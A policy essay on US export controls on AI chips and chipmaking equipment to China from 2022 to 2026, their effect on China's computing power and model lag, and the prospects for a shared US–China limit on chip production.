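On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, announced licence requirements for selling China the best AI chips and the equipment to make advanced chips. BIS gave mainly military reasons, including China's weapons programmes and the speed of its military decisions. Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* (2022) noted that the United States was acting alone and that the controls' long-term effect would depend on whether other chipmaking countries adopted similar rules.

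Japan and the Netherlands, two important suppliers of chipmaking equipment, tightened their export controls in 2023. In July, Japan began to require export licences for 23 types of equipment, and in September the Netherlands began to require them for ASML's more advanced immersion machines. The Dutch government had never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China.

The first American rules covered a chip only if it was both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia therefore sold China the H800, an H100 with slower connections. BIS closed that gap in October 2023, and Nvidia designed the H20, which calculated slowly enough to stay under the new limit.

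On 2 December 2024 BIS extended the controls to HBM. It also added more than 140 names to its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing*. In the same package, BIS claimed authority over foreign chipmaking machines that contain even one American chip. It presumes that all such machines do, so the rule covers virtually every one in the world, according to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*. However, the rule restricts sales only to certain countries and companies.

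The outgoing Biden administration issued two more rules in January 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out checks for the fabs and packaging plants that make chips for other companies. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere, with different terms for different groups of countries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

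Policy then loosened for a while. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, which is one generation behind its Blackwell chips. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for the internet company Tencent, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If Tencent's chips were all H200s, which calculate about as fast as H100s, they could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in 19 days at 40% of full speed. But none of the approved chips had shipped by May.

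The newest rule, in force since 19 November 2026, deals with chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand had become some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, and data centres there rented computing power to Chinese customers. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo.

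The draft treaty measures chips in the same unit. An H100 scores 15,840, so the threshold equals about 750 H100s. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* gives about 330 chips because it counts newer, faster ones.

At 40% of full speed, 750 H100s would take 39 days to perform 10^24 FLOP but more than ten years to perform 10^26. The threshold therefore allows modest training runs but rules out the largest. Operators can't avoid it by dividing the chips among connected sites, because BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers". A Chinese developer could apparently still rent smaller numbers of chips from several unconnected operators, although training one model across them would be difficult.

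Much of the enforcement falls on sellers. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that BIS presumes a supplier knows about the forbidden use if a data centre can't or won't tell it enough about its customers. The rule also requires licences for chips going to five countries with a higher risk of diversion, exempts computing that companies use only to recommend products or content, and formally repeals the Diffusion Rule.

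BIS now says that renting computing power to Chinese companies on a large scale has been illegal since 2023. But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had earlier advised that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside the export rules. Companies therefore had good reason for several years to think these rentals were legal, so it would be unfair to count all the rented computing power as evasion.

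### The bills in the defence act

Congress is close to writing stricter controls into law, which would make them harder for a president to relax. Negotiators have attached three bills to the annual defence act:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern, and restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would require a way to track the location of exported AI chips or to monitor the stock of them.
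- The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking machines further. American officials would first negotiate with allies and then apply US controls to foreign companies.

As of 4 December 2026, both chambers of Congress still had to vote on the final text of the defence act. The Bloomberg reporter Maggie Eastland wrote that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had approved the three additions on 3 December, which was the last agreement they needed. The House had passed its own version of the act by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*, but that version had no comparable chip provisions. Congress has passed a defence act every year for half a century, so the additions have a good chance of becoming law.

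Reports differ on how long the Overwatch ban would last. Eastland says at least 18 months, but a few days earlier Lau and colleagues had described a revised draft as a permanent ban. The MATCH Act has also become milder. An earlier draft would have stopped ASML from servicing restricted machines already in China, which Chinese fabs use to make their AI chips. ASML would now need American permission to service them.

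### How much computing power has China lost?

China has far less AI computing power than the United States. Bernstein estimates China's 2025 computing power at 14% of the American level. Epoch AI surveyed large chip clusters and found that, in May 2025, the United States had three-quarters of the computing power in the survey and China had 15%, a fifth of the American total. The survey covered only a minority of the world's AI chips.

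Both figures cover only chips inside China, not those Chinese companies rent elsewhere. They also don't show how much computing power China would have had without the controls, because American companies were spending far more on data centres. In early 2025 Alibaba announced about $53 billion of spending on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, while Microsoft planned about $80 billion for AI data centres in a single financial year. Chinese companies might have spent more if they could have bought better chips, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the controls from the effect of lower spending.

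Smuggling has replaced some of the chips China lost to the controls. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Smuggling would be a minor source of advanced chips for China at the low end of that range and one of its main sources at the high end. The estimate doesn't cover where the chips ended up, which matters because a thousand chips scattered among small resellers are much less useful for training than a thousand in one cluster.

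Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that computers with his company's chips had reached China illegally. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) quotes him as saying it happened through "our customers' customers' customer". He denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted any chips and said it had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that the Justice Department is investigating.

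The Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024 but added the company to the Entity List only on 23 November 2026. President Trump suggested that his commerce secretary might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*. If so, Chinese buyers benefited from American diplomatic caution as well as from weak inspection.

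Huawei obtained far more chips from TSMC than smugglers are thought to have brought into China in 2024. In March 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated that TSMC had made more than two million processors for Huawei's Ascend chips, after intermediaries hid that Huawei was the customer. Each Ascend 910C contains two of these processors. If a quarter of the units fail in packaging, two million processors make about 750,000 chips, roughly as many as Huawei shipped in all of 2025.

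Huawei's sales therefore overstate what Chinese fabs could make at the time. A production regime would face the same risk, since TSMC could supply chips without any smuggling if it failed to find out who had ordered them. The due diligence rule of January 2025 addressed this gap, and the November 2026 rule leaves fabs fewer ways to show that an unfamiliar designer's chip needs no licence.

By 2026 Beijing was also keeping chips out. Nvidia said in an August filing that the Chinese government had restricted sales of some H200s that Washington had licensed, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). In November Nvidia stopped shipping the H200 to China altogether. The number of chips licensed was more than half of Huawei's expected output for the year, so China turned down a great deal of computing power. American controls were therefore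 not the only cause of the shortage that followed.

The controls have probably reduced China's computing power substantially. The ban on EUV machines, which began before 2022, and the later limits on HBM look more important than the rules on finished chips, because they hold back China's own chip production. Finished chips have still reached China in several ways, often legally.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

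Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Stanford University's 2025 AI Index reported that the leading American model's advantage over the leading Chinese model fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025 on a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one.

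The second measure probably makes the gap look smaller than it is. Most people's questions are too easy to distinguish between two very good models, so models that tie on everyday questions can still differ greatly on long programming or research tasks. Epoch's index uses harder tests, but developers can tune their models to do well on tests, and Chinese companies can train on the answers of American models. Both comparisons also leave out models that developers keep to themselves, as Anthropic did with Mythos in April 2026.

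A rough calculation shows what kind of delay to expect from scarce hardware. Suppose China has one-seventh of the American computing power and equally good methods. If hardware grows 2.6-fold a year and methods improve threefold, each country can do 7.8 times as much after a year. China then reaches the present American level after

log 7 / log 7.8 = 0.95 years

or about 11 months. The measured lag of seven months is shorter. Copying could explain the difference, and so could rented chips or a greater concentration of Chinese chips in the best laboratories. The growth rates are also uncertain enough to explain some of it.

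The same formula gives a rough estimate of how long the controls have delayed China's developers. The delay is about four months if the controls halved China's computing power, and about eight months if they cut it to a quarter. Even the larger cut causes a surprisingly short delay because growth is so fast.

DeepSeek, the Chinese company often cited as proof that the controls failed, reported training its V3 model on only 2,048 H800 chips, which were legal to sell to China until October 2023. V3, released in December 2024 and later used to build DeepSeek-R1, performed close to the best American models of the time. This is good evidence that the first rules were badly drawn and that DeepSeek's engineers were skilled, but poor evidence about what a strict ban would do. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

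Chips bought before a rule also keep working for years, so the stricter controls of late 2023 and 2024 should have had much of their effect only in 2025 and 2026. During those years the US government required a licence for the H20, then agreed to grant licences, and later licensed the stronger H200, so no version of the policy has lasted long enough to show its effect clearly.

### China's response

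Nobody has measured whether Chinese or American developers took fewer precautions because of the chip controls. The available evidence is about spending, retaliation and public statements.

China has spent heavily on its own chip industry since well before 2022. A national investment fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014. A second raised 204 billion in 2019, 47% more than the first, and a third raised 344 billion (about $47 billion) in 2024, 69% more than the second. The controls seem to have accelerated an existing programme. However, the second fund is an imperfect baseline for spending before the controls, because the United States had put Huawei on the Entity List a few months earlier.

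Chinese chipmakers' behaviour changed more clearly. The share of their equipment from domestic suppliers more than tripled in the three years to 2025, and they also bought foreign machines while they still could. China's share of ASML's sales rose from about 14% in 2022 to 36% in 2024, and ASML expects it to be about 20% in 2026. Governments announced each tightening in advance or left older machines out, so the controls led to a rush of orders for the equipment they were supposed to keep scarce.

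Beijing also answered with controls of its own, on materials that Western manufacturers find hard to replace:

| Western measure | Chinese measure | Days between |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch licences for immersion machines, 30 June 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium, 3 July 2023 | 3 |
| Wider US chip rules, 17 October 2023 | Licences for some kinds of graphite, 20 October 2023 | 3 |
| US controls on HBM and more equipment, 2 December 2024 | Ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, 3 December 2024 | 1 |
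| US extension of the Entity List to subsidiaries, 29 September 2025 | Much wider controls on rare earths, 9 October 2025 | 10 |

Chipmakers use gallium and germanium directly, while rare earths are used in magnets for cars, missiles and precision machines. China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths. The timing of its restrictions on these materials suggests retaliation in each case, though Beijing must have prepared them earlier. Its first restrictions on rare earths, in April 2025, responded to American tariffs and had little to do with chips.

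The October 2025 measures worked, at least for a time. In November 2025 each government suspended its latest controls for a year. Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the remote-access rule "economic coercion" and promised "necessary measures". Each country now controls something the other needs, which may deter further escalation but also ties AI policy to disputes about tariffs and magnets.

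Huang argues that the controls have backfired. He thinks selling chips to Chinese companies keeps them dependent on American technology, while bans push them to build competing chips. Nvidia would profit from the policy he recommends, but his argument is not obviously wrong, since Huawei has taken much of a market Nvidia used to lead.

Amodei, whose company competes with Chinese developers, wrote in January 2026 that China is determined to build its own industry "one way or another". He thinks American chips only help it along in the meantime. The H200 licences came close to testing this disagreement. Washington offered the chips and Beijing restricted the purchases, which suggests that a more generous export policy can no longer make China dependent on American chips. We can't tell from this whether the same offer would have worked in 2022, before Chinese officials had seen how quickly Washington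 could cut off the supply.

### Strain among the allies

The Dutch government has cooperated reluctantly. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, warned in January 2023 that China would develop its own machines if it couldn't buy them. In October 2023 the United States extended its own rules to two older ASML models. The Netherlands began requiring licences for the same models in September 2024, which returned the licensing decisions to the Dutch government. Shortly before, the Dutch prime minister had said the government would weigh ASML's economic interests.

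The MATCH Act would reopen that argument by letting American officials restrict a Dutch company's sales if negotiations failed, even if the Dutch government objected. The threat may bring quick agreement, since ASML's machines depend on American parts. It could also give the Netherlands and Japan a reason to design machines without those parts, and would leave them less willing to join a later regime that needed their inspectors and records.

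### The lead as a reason to hurry

Supporters of export controls have a serious safety argument. In the same January essay, Amodei wrote that denying chips to autocracies would give democracies a buffer of a few years, which they could use to build powerful AI more carefully while staying ahead. His argument matches the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader takes more precautions when it is further ahead.

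However, the measured lead is seven months rather than a few years, and much of it would exist without the controls. Jensen and colleagues found that a small advantage in compute can even make a race more dangerous, and it isn't clear whether the American advantage is large enough to avoid that. A developer with a seven-month lead could run some extra tests, but it would hardly feel free to stop for a year.

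The buffer also helps only if the leader uses it to slow down. American politicians more often describe the lead as something to protect. The Trump administration called its AI plan of July 2025 *Winning the Race*. When an interviewer asked Vice-President JD Vance in May 2025 whether the United States might ever pause, he worried that China would not pause too. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, told senators in June 2026 that the American lead "has to be sustained". The hearing on chip smuggling was titled "Protecting America's AI Advantage" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

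Companies have used the same argument against regulation. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the US government for relief from state AI laws and for freedom to train on copyrighted material, arguing that both would help the US stay ahead of China. The company now asks for shared limits, so making the argument evidently doesn't commit a company to it for long.

The people who wrote the export controls already believed in a race and would probably have talked about winning it anyway. The controls may still reinforce that belief by giving both governments a way to measure who is ahead, in chips, licences and months of lead. Chinese officials can also point to the controls as proof that Washington wants to hold their country down, which would make them less likely to trust an American proposal to slow down together.

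These effects are hard to measure mainly because OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than eight weeks after the first controls. The surge in AI spending, the fear of falling behind and the rush to release products followed both events. American companies also race one another, which export controls on China neither prevent nor explain. Researchers cannot observe what China would have done without the controls, and the policy also responds to events. For instance, the remote-access rule came days after Huang resigned (he has since returned to his post) over a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive.

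From this record, I think the controls slowed Chinese developers by months, made China's drive for its own chips more urgent and had an unknown effect on safety work.

### From a one-sided control to a shared limit

The practical lessons of the chip controls carry over best to a production regime. Companies designed chips to sit just below each threshold, so the regime would need rules that inspectors can revise quickly. Buyers stockpiled machines before each deadline, so a cap should be based on output from an earlier date, as the Montreal Protocol's was when it used 1986 as its base year. A count of only the chips inside China would have missed those that Chinese companies rented in Malaysia.

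Monitoring also depends on more than technology. Nvidia and other companies had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November 2026, with the Chip Security Act close to passing, Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud companies to use software that can report where its processors are. But the records would go to American auditors, so China would hardly accept the records as impartial.

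Evidence about motives applies much less well to a shared limit. China is rushing to replace foreign equipment because its rival can cut off the supply. Under a shared limit, China would lose some of that motive if the United States stopped expanding too, although it might still want domestic fabs as insurance against the agreement collapsing. Beijing restricted rare earths to make Washington lift rules that applied only to China, and it would have less reason to retaliate if both countries had accepted the same rule.

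Smuggling might rise or fall under a shared regime. A cap would make chips scarcer and raise the price smugglers could charge. But smugglers now draw on a huge legal supply that nobody counts, whereas the regime would track every chip from the fab and oblige the Chinese authorities to help find missing ones. The past four years are weak evidence of how well that would work, because China had no reason to help.

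A shared limit would also change the value of the existing gap. While hardware grows 2.6-fold a year, having one-seventh of the American computing power puts China about 11 months behind in the earlier calculation. If both countries froze their hardware at today's levels, only better methods would close the gap, and the delay would become

log 7 / log 3 = 1.8 years

or about 21 months. An equal rule would therefore nearly double the time that China's present shortage costs it.

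## Would the United States, China and the chip-making states accept a common limit?

An equal freeze on hardware would leave China almost two years behind, so Chinese leaders have a reason to refuse it. American leaders also have a reason, because a limit would stop them from using their advantage in chips to get further ahead. The two governments discussed AI safety several times in 2026 and agreed to set up a channel for handling incidents, but they did not agree to build fewer chips or slow the development of AI models.

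### Why a deal that helps both sides can fail

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the benefits of advanced AI are worth 100 and go to whichever country wins the race. The race has a 30% chance of ending in a catastrophe that leaves both countries with nothing. If it doesn't, the United States has a 70% chance of winning and China has 30%. Racing is then worth 49 to the United States (0.7 × 0.7 × 100) and 21 to China (0.7 × 0.3 × 100), or 70 in total. If a common limit cut the chance of catastrophe to 10%, the expected total would rise to 90, and the two countries would have the extra 20 to bargain over.

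Small changes in what the two governments believe can make a deal impossible:

- If Chinese leaders think they have a 60% chance of winning, they will want at least 42. The United States still wants 49, and together that is more than 90.
- If each government values its share a quarter less because the other might cheat, the United States needs a promise of 65 and China needs 28, which is also more than 90.
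- If neither government believes in the catastrophe, the race is worth 70 to one and 30 to the other, and no agreement can improve on that.

The benefits of AI are also hard to divide. A country with a large enough lead could later break a promise to share them, so the promise might not be reliable. Chips are easier to divide because officials can count them, and a government that holds its own chips does not have to rely on another government's goodwill.

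### What the leader fears

David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, says the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts" (quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*). ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* examines the fear of losing this lead by considering what would happen if American companies slowed down and Chinese companies did not. A one-sided slowdown would be worse for the United States than a common limit.

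Chinese companies stay close to American ones partly by following them. They train on the answers of American models, copy methods that American companies have already proven, and buy the same training data a few months later for much less. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the leading Chinese ones. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that this advantage alone should put the American companies 13 months ahead, and that Chinese companies close about half of that gap by training on American models' answers.

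Sixteen is four doublings, so at that rate each doubling of computing power accounts for a little over three months of the lead. American companies that gave up half their computing power would lose about three months of their lead. They would also produce fewer new models for Chinese companies to copy, which would slow Chinese progress too. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States would lose part of its lead in such a slowdown, but probably not all of it.

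The estimate of how much copying helps is based on little evidence, and Anthropic says its new safeguards have cut the data that copiers collect by 90–99%. If the safeguards keep working, China will fall further behind, but an American slowdown will do less to slow it. A complete halt would be riskier than a slowdown, because a rival whose stock of chips kept growing would eventually catch up even without copying.

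These estimates weaken the American objection to a common limit, which would also slow the growth of China's hardware. But they weaken the case for a treaty too, because if the United States can slow down for a while without losing its lead, it doesn't need China's agreement to do so.

### What the follower would refuse

A limit that applies equally to two countries can still leave one of them permanently behind. The table compares four rules, assuming that the United States starts with seven times China's computing power and that no chips wear out.

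| Rule | American advantage after three years | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country adds chips | 7-fold | 7-fold |
| Both grow by 20% a year | 7-fold | 7-fold |
| Each adds as much every year as China has today | 2.5-fold | 2-fold |
| The United States stops, and China grows by 50% a year until it is level | 2.1-fold | None |

China has little reason to accept either of the first two rules. The last would suit China best, but a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the US Senate, and senators seem very unlikely to agree to wait while China catches up. The Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* already compares an AI deal to the Paris climate agreement, under which the United States promised early cuts while China's emissions could rise until about 2030.

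The terms that China would find fairest, those that let it catch up, could also create the closest race. That may be less safe, because close rivals take more risks in the model by Armstrong and colleagues and need closer monitoring in Gan's model.

The third rule looks like the most plausible compromise. Both governments could call it equal, because each country would get the same number of new chips. The relative gap in computing power would also close slowly enough for inspectors to gain experience. If the United States started with 16 times as much computing power as China, it would still have 3.5 times as much after five years.

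### Threatening China's chip trade

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib accept that China will not agree to stay in second place for good. They therefore argue that the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual slowdown. Unlike the export controls since 2022, the threat would be meant to secure a shared limit.

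In the earlier example, suppose that cutting off chips and chipmaking equipment would raise the American chance of winning from 70% to 80%. Racing would then be worth 56 to the United States and 14 to China. The total is still 70, so the threat would let the United States demand a larger share but would not create more room for a deal. There would be more room only if a cutoff also hurt both countries, such as through lost sales and Chinese retaliation. If each lost 10, they would have 40 to bargain over instead of 20, but the threat would be harder to believe because carrying it out would also hurt the United States.

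Threatening to withhold finished chips may no longer give the United States much bargaining power over China. Phillips-Robins (2025), in *Don’t Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China*, reported that Nvidia's H200 was about 30% more powerful than Huawei's best chip at the time, and that Huawei did not expect to match it until late 2027. He suggested selling H200s slowly and using each shipment as leverage. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) objected that China did not want the chips. The Chinese government later told companies to pause their orders and buy Chinese chips instead, according to Tech Trenches' *Why the US Wants an AI Deal With China*.

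GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* argues that China is already dependent on American chips, because otherwise nobody would smuggle them. That can be true even if the Chinese government wants companies to do without American chips, since the companies still want the best ones. A cutoff would hurt the companies, but that may not persuade the government, which would have to sign the treaty.

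Threatening to withhold memory and chipmaking supplies would give the United States more leverage. Tech Trenches reports that before the September summit, Beijing asked for relief from the controls on high-bandwidth memory. Chinese fabs also need light-sensitive coatings from Japan and spare parts for their ASML machines. But the main suppliers of these goods are South Korean, Dutch and Japanese, so the United States would need those countries' help to carry out the threat.

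Chinese leaders would also have reason to think that Trump might back down. According to GZERO Media, Chinese retaliation made him retreat in the 2025 trade war. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026) describes how the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD resume some sales to China in August 2025 in return for 15% of the revenue. When it approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip in December, it asked for 25%, according to *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (FDD, 2025). A government that earns money from these sales seems less likely to give them up for a safety treaty.

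The threat can work only if China also believes that the United States would lift the restrictions in return for an agreement. The bills now attached to the US defence act would make that harder to believe. China would also have to believe that the United States itself would slow down, which the Trump administration says it will not do.

The threat would probably speed up China's drive for self-sufficiency, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes began long before the American restrictions. Each Chinese replacement for a foreign product would weaken the next threat. Self-sufficiency might also make war more likely. Michael McFaul, a former US ambassador to Russia, argues in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China* that a China independent of the American economy would have less to lose by invading Taiwan.

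A threat alone seems more likely to speed up China's chip industry than to produce a treaty. A treaty would be more likely if the United States paired the threat with an offer, such as high-bandwidth memory for chips that inspectors can count, and accepted the same limits itself. A similar offer persuaded the Soviet Union to accept computer inspections in the 1970s.

### What the governments did in 2026

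When Trump visited Beijing in May, he and President Xi Jinping agreed to start official talks on AI, the first in two years. On 8 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was to lead the American side, dismissed the idea of a pause: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) notes that this leaves open whether he would support a pause if the Chinese were willing.

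At the September summit in Washington, the Americans wanted to cooperate against AI-directed cyberattacks and complained that Chinese companies were copying American models. China wanted looser export controls, which meant more chips rather than a limit on them. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that after three days the governments announced a channel for AI-related incidents and faster work on military crisis communications, but no major breakthrough. In November they were still working on the formal dialogue and the incident channel, according to Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026).

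The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement included this, according to VOA. At the same summit, Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. He and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in December, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027.

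Trump often argues that regulation would let China overtake the United States. Sacks said in September that China had "already rejected" slowing down, and that an AI agreement would differ from Cold War arms control because "we don't have trust and we can't verify", according to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

Sacks is right about some kinds of agreement, but his objection is much weaker against a limit on chip production than against a promise to stop improving models, because inspectors can tell whether a large fab is running but can't see a better algorithm. Inspectors would still need access to Chinese fabs to count their output, and nobody knows whether China would grant it.

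American policy could change now that Democrats have won control of Congress in the November midterm elections. One Democrat, Representative Yassamin Ansari, wants an urgent pause in advanced AI development. But GZERO Media expects Democrats and Republican critics of China to push for stricter chip controls. Congress could end up restraining American companies and cutting Chinese ones off from advanced chips, without a limit that both countries accept.

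### What China says it wants

Xi devoted one of the four parts of his speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July to AI safety, and said that countries must "ensure that AI is always under human control". *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) quotes the speech as a sign that the two governments' concerns are converging. Xiao Qian is deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The center has also written that "no major power wants to fall behind" in AI.

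Xiao criticises the United States for wanting to discuss shared risks while it expands sanctions and export controls, and China for not publicly setting out a clear agenda for the talks. The essay recommends starting with emergency contact points and avoiding new restrictions just before a meeting. The US government announced its rule on rented chips three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

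Many observers read a post by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV as China's conditions for the September talks. CCTV wrote that the two countries should separate real security threats from mere technological competition, and that the United States should first prove that its rules bind its own companies. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has mostly met the second condition, because it has delayed or restricted the release of some American models. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, sees a similar change in China, which is moving towards keeping its most capable models closed and limiting who may use them.

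However, the American rules for releasing models are secret, so Chinese officials can't check them. China has as much trouble verifying American restraint as the United States has verifying China's.

Some of China's distrust goes back to the Cold War. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* reports that when an American told a counterpart in Beijing how long the United States and the Soviet Union had taken to coordinate on nuclear weapons, the counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." Chinese officials also say that safety must not become an excuse for technological barriers. These statements are vaguer than the flat rejection Sacks describes, but neither includes an offer to limit chips.

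### What experts and companies have proposed

In September, Brookings, a Washington think tank, published *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026), with recommendations from an American scholar, Melanie Sisson of Brookings, and a Chinese scholar, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai. Both take part in a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019.

Sisson argues that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack by the United States or China on the other's nuclear command systems or most important infrastructure. Jiang wants a ban on AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons, a shared definition of "meaningful human control" and a military hotline for AI incidents. The Reuters account in The Straits Times, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, lists no limit on chips among their proposals. According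 to the account, neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

A promise about how armies use AI and a hotline between the United States and China could help prevent an accidental war, but they would do little to slow a race. The promise would not limit how much AI either country builds. Calls on a hotline may also go unanswered, as American calls to Chinese officials did in February 2023 over a suspected spy balloon.

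AI companies have gone further in asking for a slowdown. More than 1,300 employees of leading companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which urges the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed it. The letter doesn't propose a limit on chips or any other method.

In his September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei asked for restrictions on chips, but those the Associated Press describes are the existing limits on sales to China. He also wrote that pacing AI worldwide "will require cooperation with China". In a later interview, he called a shared speed limit on AI progress a long-term goal that would be very difficult to reach.

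Both aims are hard to pursue at once, because keeping chips from China protects the American lead but also gives China a reason to distrust the proposal. The Chinese foreign ministry responded by criticising "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". A common cap would also limit the chips that Amodei's own company, Anthropic, could buy.

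Bharath Reddy, a researcher at the Takshashila Institution in India, doubts that the two governments will limit AI development. In The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development*, he argues that competition keeps both companies and countries from slowing down. He expects more from incident reporting, common safety tests and identity checks for users of the most dangerous models. All three would be easier to agree on than a chip cap, largely because none would change who is ahead.

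### The states that make the chips and machines

Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands could each weaken a limit by refusing to apply it to their own companies. Yet under the MIRI draft, only the United States and China would sit on its council at first. The other governments would have to let inspectors into their most valuable factories under rules that two larger countries had written.

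The Netherlands could lose a lot of business, because ASML depends on chipmakers that are expanding. Suppose chipmakers add 20% to their fleet of machines each year and replace another 5%. If they stopped expanding, their orders would fall from 25% of the fleet to 5%, a drop of four-fifths. The real loss would be smaller, since fabs would still expand to make other kinds of chips. In return, the Dutch government would no longer have to restrict ASML's sales to China to protect a lead that mostly benefits American companies.

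A cap would affect South Korea mainly through high-bandwidth memory, most of which goes into AI chips. Higher prices could make up for some of the lost sales. Samsung and SK Hynix also own large memory plants in China, so they have a lot to lose if the United States and China keep imposing controls on each other. Japanese companies sell equipment, parts and chemicals to Chinese chipmakers and might prefer a shared limit to further bans. But Japan also belongs to Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on AI supply chains without China, and a common limit would require working with China.

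Taiwan has the most at stake. McFaul writes that splitting the semiconductor industry would hurt Taiwanese companies in particular. A cap that kept trade open would avoid that harm, and TSMC could charge more for scarce chips. But many people in Taiwan believe other countries would defend the island partly because they need its chips, so Taiwan's government would be wary of any plan to move production elsewhere or make the island's chips less important.

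Taiwan's status is another problem, since China claims the island and objects when it joins international bodies as a state. Even so, the International Atomic Energy Agency has inspected Taiwan's nuclear plants for decades, although Taiwan is not a member. A chip regime could copy that arrangement, but Taiwan would want guarantees that inspectors would not pass TSMC's methods to Chinese competitors.

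The United States and China could pay these countries for their losses. A cap would raise chip prices, and governments could tax part of the extra profit to compensate equipment makers and suppliers. Washington and Beijing could also give the four governments votes on the council, which those governments might value more than money.

### Who would be in charge?

Critics also object to the power a common limit would give the people who run it. The Dossier predicts that the signatories of the "Pacing the Frontier" letter would staff any committee that slows AI down, because few other people know the field as well. They would then decide which progress was too dangerous, relying mostly on their own judgement.

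A limit on chips would leave less room for this kind of judgement than a general power to slow AI down would. Inspectors would check whether a fab had exceeded its quota rather than decide whether a model is frightening. But the committee would still have to choose the quota and divide the chips, which would give it a great deal of power over companies whose value depends on how many chips they can get.

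A limit could also be unfair to countries that have few chips today. In Epoch's survey of large clusters, countries other than the United States and China had about 10% of the computing power, although almost four-fifths of the world's people live in them. If governments froze these shares, most countries would have a stronger complaint than China, similar to the one against the unequal terms of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

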